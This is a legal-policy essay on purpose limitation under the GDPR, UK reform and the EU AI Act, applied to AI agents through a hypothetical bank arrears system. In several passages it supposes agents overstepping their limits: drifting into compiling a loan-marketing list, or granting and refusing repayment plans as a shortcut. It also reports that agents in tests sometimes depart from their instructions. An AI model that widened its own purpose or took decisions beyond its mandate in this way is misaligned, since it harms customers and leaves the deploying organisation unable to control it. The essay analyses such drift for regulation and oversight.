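The AEPD has published the most detailed guidance. It describes agents as means of processing and adds that using one is never a purpose in itself. It recommends imagining that a person or an outside firm does the same work. In its main example, an agent notices a trip in an employee's diary, compares hotels and transport, and makes the bookings. The legal questions about purpose, necessity and access are the same as if an office assistant or a travel agency had arranged the trip.

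This comparison is a sensible starting point, and it stops organisations from treating agents as legally mysterious. But it has limits, some of which appear in the AEPD's own text. The same input can lead an agent to take different sequences of actions at different times, so advance checks are less reliable. After watching an assistant book ten trips, a manager knows roughly how the eleventh will go, but ten successful runs of an agent are weaker evidence of how the next will go.

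The guidance is also not quite consistent about where an agent's purposes come from. One passage says that agents depend on goals and rules set by their developers, the team that deploys and configures them, and the user who gives them a task. Another says that agents can "add additional purposes" to the processing, and the AEPD lists new purposes among the things a controller may have to deal with. The two statements are compatible if the second describes what can happen while an agent pursues a goal that people gave it. For example, the agent that ranks customers for loans may have started from an instruction to improve the bank's results in arrears cases.

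The AEPD lists misalignment as a data-protection threat and defines it as an autonomous agent pursuing goals that diverge from those of the user or the organisation, or from legal obligations. It classes misalignment, weak governance and excessive data retention as threats from authorised processing, and deals with attacks by outsiders separately. A bank whose agent drifts into marketing could therefore not present this as a security incident that happened to it. The AEPD also warns organisations against blaming only the employee who supervised the agent, since the controller chose the agent and designed the processing.

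In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator, listed purposes "being set too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks" among the new risks. Its examples of poor implementation include systems with no clear purposes and systems connected to databases that they don't need. The ICO also says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

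The AEPD and the ICO agree on who is responsible, but they emphasise opposite errors. The AEPD is concerned about agents that go beyond their purpose, and the ICO about purposes so wide that an agent could hardly go beyond them. An organisation that corrects one error can easily commit the other. If the bank tells its agent "to manage customer relationships", nothing the agent does will look like a new purpose, but the bank will not have specified a purpose at all. Writing "to offer affordable repayment plans" sets a real limit, and the bank will then have to deal with agents that cross it.

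The European Data Protection Supervisor (November 2025) and Turkey's data-protection authority, the KVKK (March 2026), have also published on agents. The Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions under a separate regulation, and the KVKK applies Turkish law, so neither supervises commercial banks in the European Union.

None of these publications is binding, and the ICO presents its report as "early thoughts". In the EU, the GDPR and the CJEU's judgments bind national courts. The EDPB's guidelines do not, although national regulators generally follow them and a bank that ignored them would be taking a risk. British courts apply the UK GDPR. They may take account of the Digi judgment but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after the post-Brexit transition ended.

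### What Article 22 adds

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use special categories of data.

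Refusing someone a repayment plan would very likely count as significant. The AEPD's criteria, taken from the Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines, are whether the decision can significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it can lead to exclusion or discrimination. By contrast, the AEPD's example of an agent that selects events for employees based on their declared interests involves no such decision.

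Marketing usually falls outside Article 22 because an advertisement seldom has a significant effect. However, the Working Party's 2017 guidelines made an exception, close to the bank's case, for someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and takes on more debt as a result. If the bank's system chose the recipients by itself, the marketing list could breach Article 22 as well as purpose limitation.

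An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on the score to decide whether to give someone a contract. An agent produces many intermediate results of this kind. If bank staff nearly always accept the agent's estimate of who can keep up a repayment plan, a court might treat the estimate itself as the automated decision.

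But Article 22 does not require anyone to approve a purpose. An employee who reviews each refusal of a repayment plan decides about one customer and may know nothing about what else the system does with that customer's data. A bank could comply with Article 22 in every arrears case while its agent compiled the marketing list. Conversely, a bank with a carefully approved purpose may still let software make a decision that the article reserves for people.

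### The British reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed both sets of rules in the United Kingdom. Its main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026.

The Act added Article 8A, on purpose limitation, to the British text. It sets out much the same five factors as the European test, so the analysis of the marketing list hardly changes. It also treats certain new purposes as compatible regardless of those factors. These include responding to an emergency, detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, but not selling loans. A controller that originally relied on consent has fewer ways to change the purpose without asking for consent again.

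A British bank's early-warning scheme seems unlikely to count as safeguarding vulnerable people when the customers have only lost their wages, because the Act defines vulnerability narrowly, covering people who need care or can't protect themselves from harm. The bank would do better to rely on the ordinary factors. Parliament chose the listed purposes and ministers can amend the list by regulations, but a system cannot add to it.

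The Act made larger changes to the rules on automated decisions, replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These let an organisation use software alone to take significant decisions on most legal bases. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, allow them to make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO is updating its guidance on automated decisions to reflect the Act and planned to begin public consultations in 2026.

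A British bank therefore has to meet fewer preconditions than a bank in the European Union before letting its system refuse repayment plans. The stricter rules still apply in the UK to decisions based on special categories of data, including health data. If a model gives weight to the pharmacy payments, its decision may fall under those rules without anyone at the bank realising.

### The proposed European amendments

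In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have turned the right in Article 22 into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the European Union, seem to have rejected this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights organisations, reported in March that a draft Council text had dropped it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) doesn't list Article 22 among the GDPR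 changes. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to adopt its position, and talks between the institutions will follow.

The proposal closest to purpose limitation is a new Article 88 bis, on AI and "legitimate interest", one of the six legal bases for processing personal data. An organisation relying on this basis must identify a precise interest, show that the processing is necessary and weigh the interest against people's rights. Under the Commission's wording, processing for the development and operation of AI "may be pursued for legitimate interests". The European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) reports that the Council moved the clause into a non-binding recital in May and restored it to the main text in September.

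According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the privacy group noyb objects that the new article would make processing lawful because it involves AI, whatever the purpose. The group argues that the GDPR now allows processing for defined purposes, such as preventing fraud. Max Schrems, a lawyer who campaigns with noyb, adds that personalised advertising that is now unlawful without consent could become lawful if a company used AI to carry it out.

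The objection is partly right, but the claim that AI processing would become generally lawful looks too strong. The European Law Blog explains that the clause keeps the three-part test for legitimate interest. It makes the narrower criticism that legislators would settle in advance part of what each organisation now has to prove. It also notes that nobody can test an interest described in broad or shifting terms, which is a problem for any agent that revises its aims as it works.

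Even on noyb's reading, Article 88 bis would give the bank only a legal basis. Purpose limitation is a separate requirement, so the compatibility test would still apply to records the bank collected to offer repayment plans.

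## Does the EU AI Act require objectives to be set by people?

No provision of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a person to have set the objective that an AI system optimises. The Act regulates AI systems as products, whether or not they handle personal data. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes it as product-safety law with some concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR enshrines fundamental rights directly. The company that supplies a system must state what the system is for, and several duties under the Act depend on that statement. The Commission's first draft contained words that look like a requirement for people to set objectives, and their removal is easy to misread.

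### How "human-defined" left the definition

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The European Commission used the same phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In November 2023 the OECD's member countries approved a new definition, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and doesn't mention humans. The final Act follows the new wording closely. According to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*, the OECD wanted to take account of five years of technical progress and to align definitions around the world.

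The OECD (2024) explained the revision in a memorandum. An objective is explicit when a developer writes it into the system, for example as a quantity to maximise. It can also be implicit in rules or training data. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights without representing the rule's aim, which is to avoid accidents. A language model that learns to imitate human text can pick up aims that nobody programmed. The OECD also mentions systems whose objectives nobody fully knows in advance, such as a recommender that gradually learns what a user likes.

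"Human-defined" is a good description of the first kind but doesn't fit the last two well. For example, the bank might train its arrears system to imitate the past decisions of its most experienced staff. If those staff tended to give better plans to customers who complained, the system may learn to do the same, although no one at the bank defined that as an objective.

The OECD still maintains that a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who started its development, though it accepts that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. Tracing an objective to a person gives a reason to hold someone responsible for it, but doesn't show that anyone approved it. The preference for complainers, for example, traces back to whoever trained the system, but that person neither chose it nor knew about it.

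The change of wording affects only the definition of an "AI system", which determines which systems the Act covers. The 2021 phrase would not have required anyone to define objectives, but it would have let a supplier argue that a system which had learned its own objectives fell outside the Act. Deleting the phrase removed that argument without giving systems permission to set their own objectives. Unlike Dubai's Regulation 10, the AI Act has no rule on when a system may do so.

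### A system's objective and its intended purpose

The Act does require people to specify an intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the "use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

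The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the difference. Objectives are internal to the system and concern the tasks it performs and their results. The intended purpose is "externally oriented" and covers the setting in which people will use the system and how they must operate it. In the Commission's example, an office assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Whether it fulfils that purpose also depends on the data, the instructions for use and the surrounding workflow. (The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.)

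Suppose the bank buys its arrears system from a software company. The company's documentation gives the intended purpose as helping banks offer affordable repayment plans to customers in arrears, using account records, with an employee confirming each refusal. The objective is still to maximise the share of plans that customers keep for six months. According to Recital 12 of the Act, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. A version that offers plans only to customers with the steadiest wages meets the objective better but serves the intended purpose less well, and this mismatch is not in itself a breach.

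An intended purpose also differs from a purpose under the GDPR in who decides it. The provider writes one intended purpose for everyone who buys the product, while each controller determines why it processes its own customers' data. If the software company listed loan marketing among the intended uses, the bank could follow the manual exactly and still breach purpose limitation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and restates that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two articles.

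Both exceptions allow new uses of data that legislators chose. Article 59 lets developers of certain public-interest systems reuse, in a regulatory sandbox (a test environment under official supervision), data collected for other purposes. Article 4a allows the use of special categories of data to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended this permission to deployers. The bank might therefore use health data to check whether its system treats ill customers worse, but only if no other data would do, and it would have to delete the data afterwards.

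### What ties a system to its intended purpose

The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, according to Legal 500's practitioners' note *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The arrears system is probably high-risk because it estimates whether people can keep up payments. However, the supplier could argue that a bank that has already lent the money is no longer assessing creditworthiness. A very simple version might fall outside the Act altogether, because the European Commission excludes some systems based on established methods such as logistic regression.

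The provider of a high-risk system has to describe the system's intended purpose in its technical documentation and instructions for use. Under Article 3(12), sales material also counts towards defining that purpose, so a provider that advertises its product as a way to find new borrowers can't rely on a manual that mentions only repayment plans.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks of using the system as intended and evaluate those that could arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example would be an employee passing the income estimates to the sales team.

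A system that starts ranking customers for marketing without being instructed to fits this definition poorly, because nobody has misused it. It makes more sense to treat the ranking as a risk of ordinary use, which the provider must identify if it is foreseeable. A supplier of agents could hardly claim that unplanned subgoals are unforeseeable when the OECD describes them in its official explanation of what an AI system is. The Act doesn't forbid a system to form its own objectives, but it requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider what happens if the system does so.

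Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duty. The deployer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, and it must monitor how the system operates. If the instructions limit the system to repayment plans and the system compiles a marketing list, whether the bank met this duty will depend on whether its measures were appropriate. A bank that had connected the system to its marketing database for no particular reason would struggle to show that they were.

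Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank bought a tool for drafting letters and used it to decide which customers can afford a plan, it would take on the provider's duties, including conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements). The original supplier would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but under the European Union's 2026 amendments it would normally have to give the bank technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

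This rule on changed purposes applies only when the new purpose makes a system high-risk. The marketing list is probably not a high-risk use, because it predicts who will buy a loan rather than assessing who can repay it, so turning the arrears system into a marketing tool would not trigger the rule. (A regulator might still call the change a substantial modification if the system also went on handling repayment plans.) Under the GDPR, however, the marketing list was the clearest change of purpose in the example. Using the letter-drafting tool to judge affordability may be only a change of means under the GDPR, because the bank is still trying to offer affordable plans, but it has the most serious consequences under the AI Act. A bank's compliance with one law is therefore weak evidence that it complies with the other.

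### An agent with no narrow purpose

These rules work best for products with a definite use, but Article 25 also expressly covers general-purpose systems. Suppose the bank subscribes to an AI agent that the supplier describes as an office assistant, and connects the agent to the bank's email and customer records. If a manager tells the agent to decide which customers can afford a repayment plan, the bank has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

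It seems right to hold the bank responsible, since only the bank knows what task it gave the agent. But the bank would then have to document and manage the risks of a system built on a model it didn't train, possibly without help. The amended Article 25(2) releases the original supplier from its duty to cooperate if the supplier "has clearly specified" that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, but a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses may refuse to sign. The bank would then have to keep the agent away from high-risk decisions.

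This assumes that the bank knows what the agent is doing. Suppose the manager only asks the agent to clear a backlog of letters from customers in arrears, and the agent starts granting and refusing plans because that is the quickest way to close a letter. It is unclear who changed the intended purpose. The agent can't have done so in the legal sense, because the provider states the intended purpose and Article 25 applies to deployers, distributors and other parties. The bank could say that it never decided on the new use.

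The bank's argument is weak in this case because the bank gave the agent a task with an obvious shortcut, which was to make decisions about plans, and gave it the power to make those decisions. But the argument gets stronger as the agent's step becomes harder to predict, and no court seems to have ruled on the point.

A supplier could also try to avoid the problem by describing its agent as suitable for any business task, so that no use would depart from the intended purpose. But "any business task" arguably includes assessing creditworthiness, which would make the agent high-risk from the start. Suppliers therefore have good reason to list the uses they exclude. The intended purpose of a general-purpose agent may then be defined largely by exclusions, which give little guidance on whether a use that nobody thought of is acceptable.

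In 2026, the legislators added two prohibitions that rely less on stated purposes. They cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design makes this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. The second test is closer to Dubai's phrase "capable of", because it depends on what the system can do, regardless of its documentation. The Act has no equivalent ban on releasing an office agent that foreseeably starts making credit decisions.

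Supervision may be divided too. The European Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority over many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That authority covers deployers only if they belong to the same group. If the bank's supplier makes both the agent and the model, the AI Office would examine the supplier while a national authority examined the bank. Neither would automatically see both the agent's design and the records of what it did at the bank.

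### When the duties begin to apply

None of the high-risk duties described above applies yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to start, and set new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 25 and 26:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and creditworthiness assessment | 2 December 2027 |
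| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, which would cover an agent that chats with customers about their arrears.

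A high-risk system that a supplier first puts on the market before the relevant date is also exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. This could matter for systems that learn in use. An arrears system put on the market in November 2027 might behave quite differently two years later even if nobody has changed its design, and it is doubtful whether such purpose drift would end the exemption.

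### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) have been preparing guidelines on how the AI Act and data-protection law fit together. The EDPB confirmed in *109th Plenary meeting* that it was working on them with the AI Office. The guidelines do not seem to have been published, even as a draft.

The expected date for guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact has moved several times. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*, reported that the European Data Protection Supervisor forecast early 2026. In March, an EU official said that work on the guidelines would not wait for the legislative amendments and that a draft would follow in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*. By June, IAPP, an association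 of privacy professionals, expected a draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year, according to its column *A view from Brussels*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted guidelines in September, but its summary of that meeting mentions only fines and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. For now, a bank has no official answer on how far it can rely on a supplier's statement of intended purpose when it specifies its own purpose under the GDPR.

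## Why should people, and not systems, set purposes?

The laws described so far mostly assume that people set purposes. Dubai allows an exception, but not for high-risk processing. The main reasons for requiring people to set purposes are that a purpose is the standard for judging everything else about the processing, that someone has to answer for it, that people can object only to uses they can foresee, and that data give power to whoever holds them. All four reasons have some force, but they don't all support the same rule.

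### The standard for judging the data

The purpose for which an organisation holds data determines how much it may hold and for how long. If a system may choose its own purpose, it can choose one that fits whatever data it tries to collect.

Suppose the bank's arrears system could use customers' social-media posts, which it doesn't need for repayment plans. Suppose also that the system is allowed to adopt further purposes, and adopts "to anticipate changes in customers' lives that affect their finances". Posts about a divorce or a new job are highly relevant to that purpose, and few other sources would do as well, so the bank can now show that it needs them. It can also keep them for years, since people's lives keep changing. The bank still carries out a necessity assessment, but the assessment can no longer rule out using the posts.

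Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, give a smaller example of the same circularity. An online shop asks for a customer's full date of birth to recommend products. The date is irrelevant unless the recommendations are astrological, but an ill-intentioned shop could declare that they are. Biega and Finck answer that the law would still limit the shop to data that astrological recommendations need. This is true but not very reassuring, because the shop could invent another purpose to justify collecting the customer's home address.

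In that example people invent the purpose, so the problem isn't limited to software. The remedy is to set the purpose before anyone judges the data against it, and in principle a system could do that and be held to the purpose it set. The circularity is therefore a better argument for setting purposes in advance than for having people set them.

Systems do make the problem worse, though. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, argue that every new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the organisation first collected the data, even after several changes. Otherwise an organisation could compare each new use only with the previous one. The bank's system might go from offering repayment plans to predicting who will need one, then to predicting who will need credit, and then to ranking customers for loans. Each purpose is close to the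 one before, but the last is very different from offering repayment plans. A marketing department could drift in the same way, but its staff would have to meet several times to agree on the changes, and somebody might object.

A system may also be a poor judge of whether its new purpose is compatible with the old one. Biega and Finck suggest that a computer could treat two purposes as compatible when their measures of success are positively correlated. A shop that collected product ratings to recommend hiking gear could then use them to recommend hiking clothes, if customers' tastes in the two are correlated. Biega and Finck mention spurious correlations as a difficulty, but in the bank's case a genuine correlation would cause the trouble. Accurate income figures make repayment plans more affordable and loan marketing more profitable, so the marketing list might well pass this test. Neither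 measure of success includes the likely harm to customers, which counts against the list.

### Someone to answer for the choice

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes accountability, the requirement that a controller be able to demonstrate that it complies, as the GDPR's conceptual innovation. This requirement does not imply that a person must have chosen the purpose, because an organisation can be liable for a purpose that nobody there chose. This is true of Dubai's deployers and, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), of controllers that deploy agents in the European Union.

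Answering for a decision also means giving reasons for it. Suppose a customer asks why the bank checked her account for missed wage payments. If a manager approved the early-warning scheme, he can explain what he expected it to achieve and why he thought the intrusion was acceptable. If the system adopted the scheme on its own, the bank can compensate her and perhaps reconstruct an explanation from its records, but nobody considered her interests before the search. This better version of the argument requires a person to have considered the particular purpose, though not to have come up with it.

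*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes too far in rejecting the idea that an agent broadens its own purpose. It argues that an agent is strictly bound by its instructions and tools, so if it uses more personal data than necessary, a developer has failed to restrict its access. That is a sensible place to look for responsibility, but instructions don't bind an agent in the way that access permissions do, and agents in tests sometimes depart from their instructions. Even perfect access controls wouldn't solve the bank's problem, because the repayment plans and the marketing list can use exactly the same records.

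### Uses that people can foresee

People can refuse a use of their data, or take their business elsewhere, only if they know about that use. According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), purpose limitation should mean that people who agree to one use don't have to worry about unrelated ones. Funta and Kohlenz add that people have meaningful influence only when their data is collected. A customer who knew that the bank would use her missed payments to sell her a loan might have gone to a debt charity before talking to the bank.

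Biega and Finck cite British research from 2019 in which 63 per cent of people accepted that advertising pays for online services. Only 36 per cent did so after the researchers explained that companies use personal data beyond browsing history to personalise the advertisements. This suggests that many people would object if they understood what was happening, and that they often don't understand it, even when humans have set and published the purposes. Biega and Finck also argue that people's expectations follow practice, so as intrusive uses become normal, a test based on what people reasonably expect will allow more of them.

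When a system sets the purposes for using customers' data, customers will find it harder to foresee them, because even the bank doesn't know them when it collects the data. But a customer also can't foresee how the bank's next head of marketing will want to use her data. In both cases she depends on advance notice, which the bank can't give if it doesn't know the purpose.

### The power that data confer

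The German census judgment's concern about stockpiled data applies to companies as well as the state. A bank with ten years of someone's transactions knows a great deal about that person's weaknesses, and a fixed purpose restricts how it may use that knowledge. If the bank's software may define purposes, the bank can use the records in any profitable way the software finds, without employing anyone to think of those uses.

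However, the manager who approves purposes also works for the bank, so requiring approval may slow the bank down but doesn't give customers any more power. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a more radical change, under which an agent could process personal data only as necessary for a task the user has specified. Anything further would need the user's informed consent. A customer who asked for a repayment plan would authorise the income estimate but not the marketing list. The rule would also block the early warnings unless customers agreed to them beforehand, since few people ask for help with arrears they don't expect.

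If power is the main concern, whether a person or a system sets the purpose matters less than whether anyone outside the bank can refuse it.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that machine learning is useful largely because it finds patterns people did not anticipate. A rule that fixes purposes in advance could therefore exclude some of the most valuable results, which nobody could have named when the data were collected. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued in 2016 that big data would reach its potential only if organisations gathered data on an unprecedented scale and reused them repeatedly for different purposes. Biega and Finck, who quote them, accept that reuse can be beneficial and give the example of training a model on recordings from voice-operated devices to predict speakers' health.

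Purpose limitation also restricts data sharing among scientists. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) explains that researchers need participants' consent to release their personal data as open data, because open data can be used for any purpose. Without consent, researchers can still publish aggregate results such as regression tables, but other scientists may want the underlying records.

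Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, two Dutch law professors, expected that legislators would have to abandon purpose limitation. They still wanted limits on companies, so in *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* they proposed a single test for personal data, from collection and reuse to destruction. An account of the paper on the website of the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, describes the proposal as abandoning purpose limitation as a separate criterion. The Dutch legal scholar Bart van der Sloot asked in the title of his response whether such an overhaul was necessary or destructive. Moerel and Prins (2017) defended their report in *Discussie over gegevensbescherming en de ‘Homo Digitalis’*.

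Legislators have so far made exceptions to purpose limitation rather than abolish it. One draft of the GDPR by the Council of the European Union would have let a controller use data for an incompatible purpose if its legitimate interests outweighed those of the person concerned. Moerel and Prins's *On the Death of Purpose Limitation* reported at the time that the Article 29 Working Party and many campaign groups feared this would make the principle meaningless. The final regulation doesn't contain the clause. The United Kingdom has also kept the principle but added to the list of compatible purposes, which the ICO explained in new guidance, according to RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026).

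Finding a pattern and acting on it are different steps, which makes the objection weaker than it looks. Biega and Finck suggest that training a model on aggregate data might count as statistics, which the GDPR favours, whereas applying the model to an individual would not. The bank could discover from its aggregate records that arrears tend to follow two months after wages stop, and then decide whether to search individual accounts. It would still find the unexpected pattern, though somewhat later than if the system had been free to act.

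The legal basis for this arrangement isn't secure. Funta and Kohlenz argue that an organisation can't rely on the exception for statistics if it then uses the results to profile individuals, which is what the bank would intend to do. In some systems, the statistical step can't be separated from the profiling. Certain recommendation methods, for example, train the model on everyone's data and produce each person's results from the same data.

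Purposes are harder to set for agents that learn continually. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that such an agent may collect much of its data after deployment, and that there may be no single original purpose to tie later processing to. The best available answer is probably to give each task its own purpose and keep the agent's memory of different tasks separate, as the Spanish regulator recommends. That would make a general assistant less attractive, since part of its appeal is that it remembers things from one task to the next.

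### How much data a fixed purpose needs

Biega and Finck reviewed the computing research and found that systems could often work with much less data, although critics claim that modern systems need more than the principle allows. In 2008 Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz showed that each additional piece of information about users improved personalised search by less than the one before. Later researchers found similar diminishing returns in machine translation, image recognition and product recommendations. In simulations, recommender systems also worked well after discarding older data. Biega and colleagues randomly shuffled search queries or product ratings in users' profiles and still obtained good personalisation within certain limits on lost accuracy.

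Some techniques can apply these findings directly. One predicts how a model's performance will improve with more data, and stops collection when the expected gain is too small. Another removes some facts about each person and makes others less precise, for instance by replacing an exact age with an age range.

Biega and Finck acknowledge that these results have limits. A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss for particular people or groups. An organisation that deletes data about sex or ethnicity may also be unable to check whether its system discriminates. There was no established method for working out which facts about an individual a service needed. An organisation could also choose an algorithm that needs a lot of data, and then cite the algorithm as its reason for collecting the data.

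The evidence mostly concerns search and recommendation and predates today's AI agents. It is good evidence against the claim that a system with a fixed purpose must collect everything. But Mayer-Schönberger and Padova were mainly interested in new uses of data, and diminishing returns within one use don't show how much an organisation would gain from another. The bank may need only six months of salary payments to offer good repayment plans, but it could still miss something valuable by not looking for other uses.

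### Broad wording and routine approval

Another objection is that requiring people to set purposes achieves little if they can write whatever they like. Biega and Finck largely agree, and describe the duty to specify a purpose as mainly "an exercise in skilled legal drafting". A video service that says its purpose is to improve user experience will probably fail to meet the duty, but one that writes "provide personalized video recommendations" will probably meet it, although it may use the data in the same way. The rule can also reward dishonesty, because a company may list purposes it doesn't yet pursue in case it wants them later.

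Regulators have rejected some purposes. In 2014 the Dutch authority ordered Google to stop relying on "the provision of the Google service", which it found too vague. In 2020 the Spanish authority fined a bank for processing a customer's data for sixteen years after the relationship had ended. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" can be a purpose, because the term describes a method and customers cannot learn from it what will happen to them. They treat training, validating and applying a model as separate stages, any of which may involve a new purpose.

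Biega and Finck think that the ban on incompatible uses restricts companies more than the duty to specify a purpose. Once a company has said that it needs an address for billing, it can't use the address to recommend nearby shops. But the company itself is the first to judge whether a new use is compatible, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether a published purpose matches what a system does.

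Approval has the same weakness. A manager who receives forty proposals a week may accept them all, and people who supervise automated systems often miss mistakes. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), an organisation must have both policies for reviewing an AI system's decisions and technical limits on what the system can process. This seems right, but technical limits don't replace approval, because someone still has to decide which uses to permit.

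Some of the burden that critics attribute to purpose limitation may come from uncertainty about what it allows. *The principle of purpose limitation in data protection laws*, a page about a doctoral thesis from the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues that codes of conduct and certificates can reduce this uncertainty and so help innovation.

### Attaching purposes to trained models

All of these rules attach a purpose to personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that this leaves out the trained model, which can be more powerful than the data behind it. In their example, psychiatric patients let a university hospital use their voice recordings for research. The researchers train a model that predicts depression and anxiety from speech. If they effectively anonymise both the recordings and the model, the GDPR no longer covers either, and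 they could sell both to an insurance company.

The insurer could then run the model on people who phone its hotline. The GDPR would apply again, but applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance. The prediction might also be only one input to a larger risk score, so nobody would ever see a diagnosis. Purpose limitation would not have helped the callers earlier, because it protects only the patients who provided the recordings.

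Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to close this gap. The first would allow developers to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymised one, would have to establish the dataset's original purpose and keep to it. The second would require developers to consider possible later uses, including unintended ones, and register the model with a public authority if any of these were high-risk. The authority could forbid open publication of such a model and require the developer to keep it on the developer's own servers and give access only for compatible uses.

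The insurance example is persuasive, and the rules would suit a model like this one, with a narrow function and a known source of sensitive data. They are much harder to apply to general-purpose models. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that technical constraints once tied data to their uses, because recordings labelled for seizures could only train a model for seizures. Newer models can learn from unlabelled data collected for many reasons, without anyone choosing a task before training. If such a model could serve only the purposes common to all its sources, it might have no permitted use. If the developer could instead state a purpose as wide as "medical care", one of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's own examples, the limit would exclude the insurer but allow almost anything a hospital might want to do.

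Purpose limitation is also difficult to apply in practice. Someone who obtains an old anonymised dataset may be unable to find out why it was collected. Almost any capable language model could be used to screen job applicants, so the registration duty would cover nearly all of them. Once a developer has published a model, people can copy it and ignore its stated purpose.

The gap may also be somewhat narrower than the example suggests. Funta and Kohlenz read a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board as a warning against assuming that AI models escape purpose limitation because their developers call them anonymous. If a model still contains personal data, the GDPR already applies to it. But in a June 2025 talk at Oxford, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff still said that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act covers the reuse of trained models and anonymised data.

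### A ban or prior approval?

None of these arguments requires a purpose to originate with a person. To prevent circularity, somebody must fix the purpose before judging the data. Customers must be able to learn about it in time, and someone must have considered it carefully enough to give reasons. An organisation can meet these conditions if a person approves each purpose before the processing begins, even when software proposed it. The concern about the bank's power remains, but banning the software's proposals wouldn't resolve it.

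A ban would also be easy to get around. A manager could read the system's report that arrears follow two months after wages stop, then write the early-warning purpose herself. The purpose would then be human-defined, but nothing would have changed for the customers.

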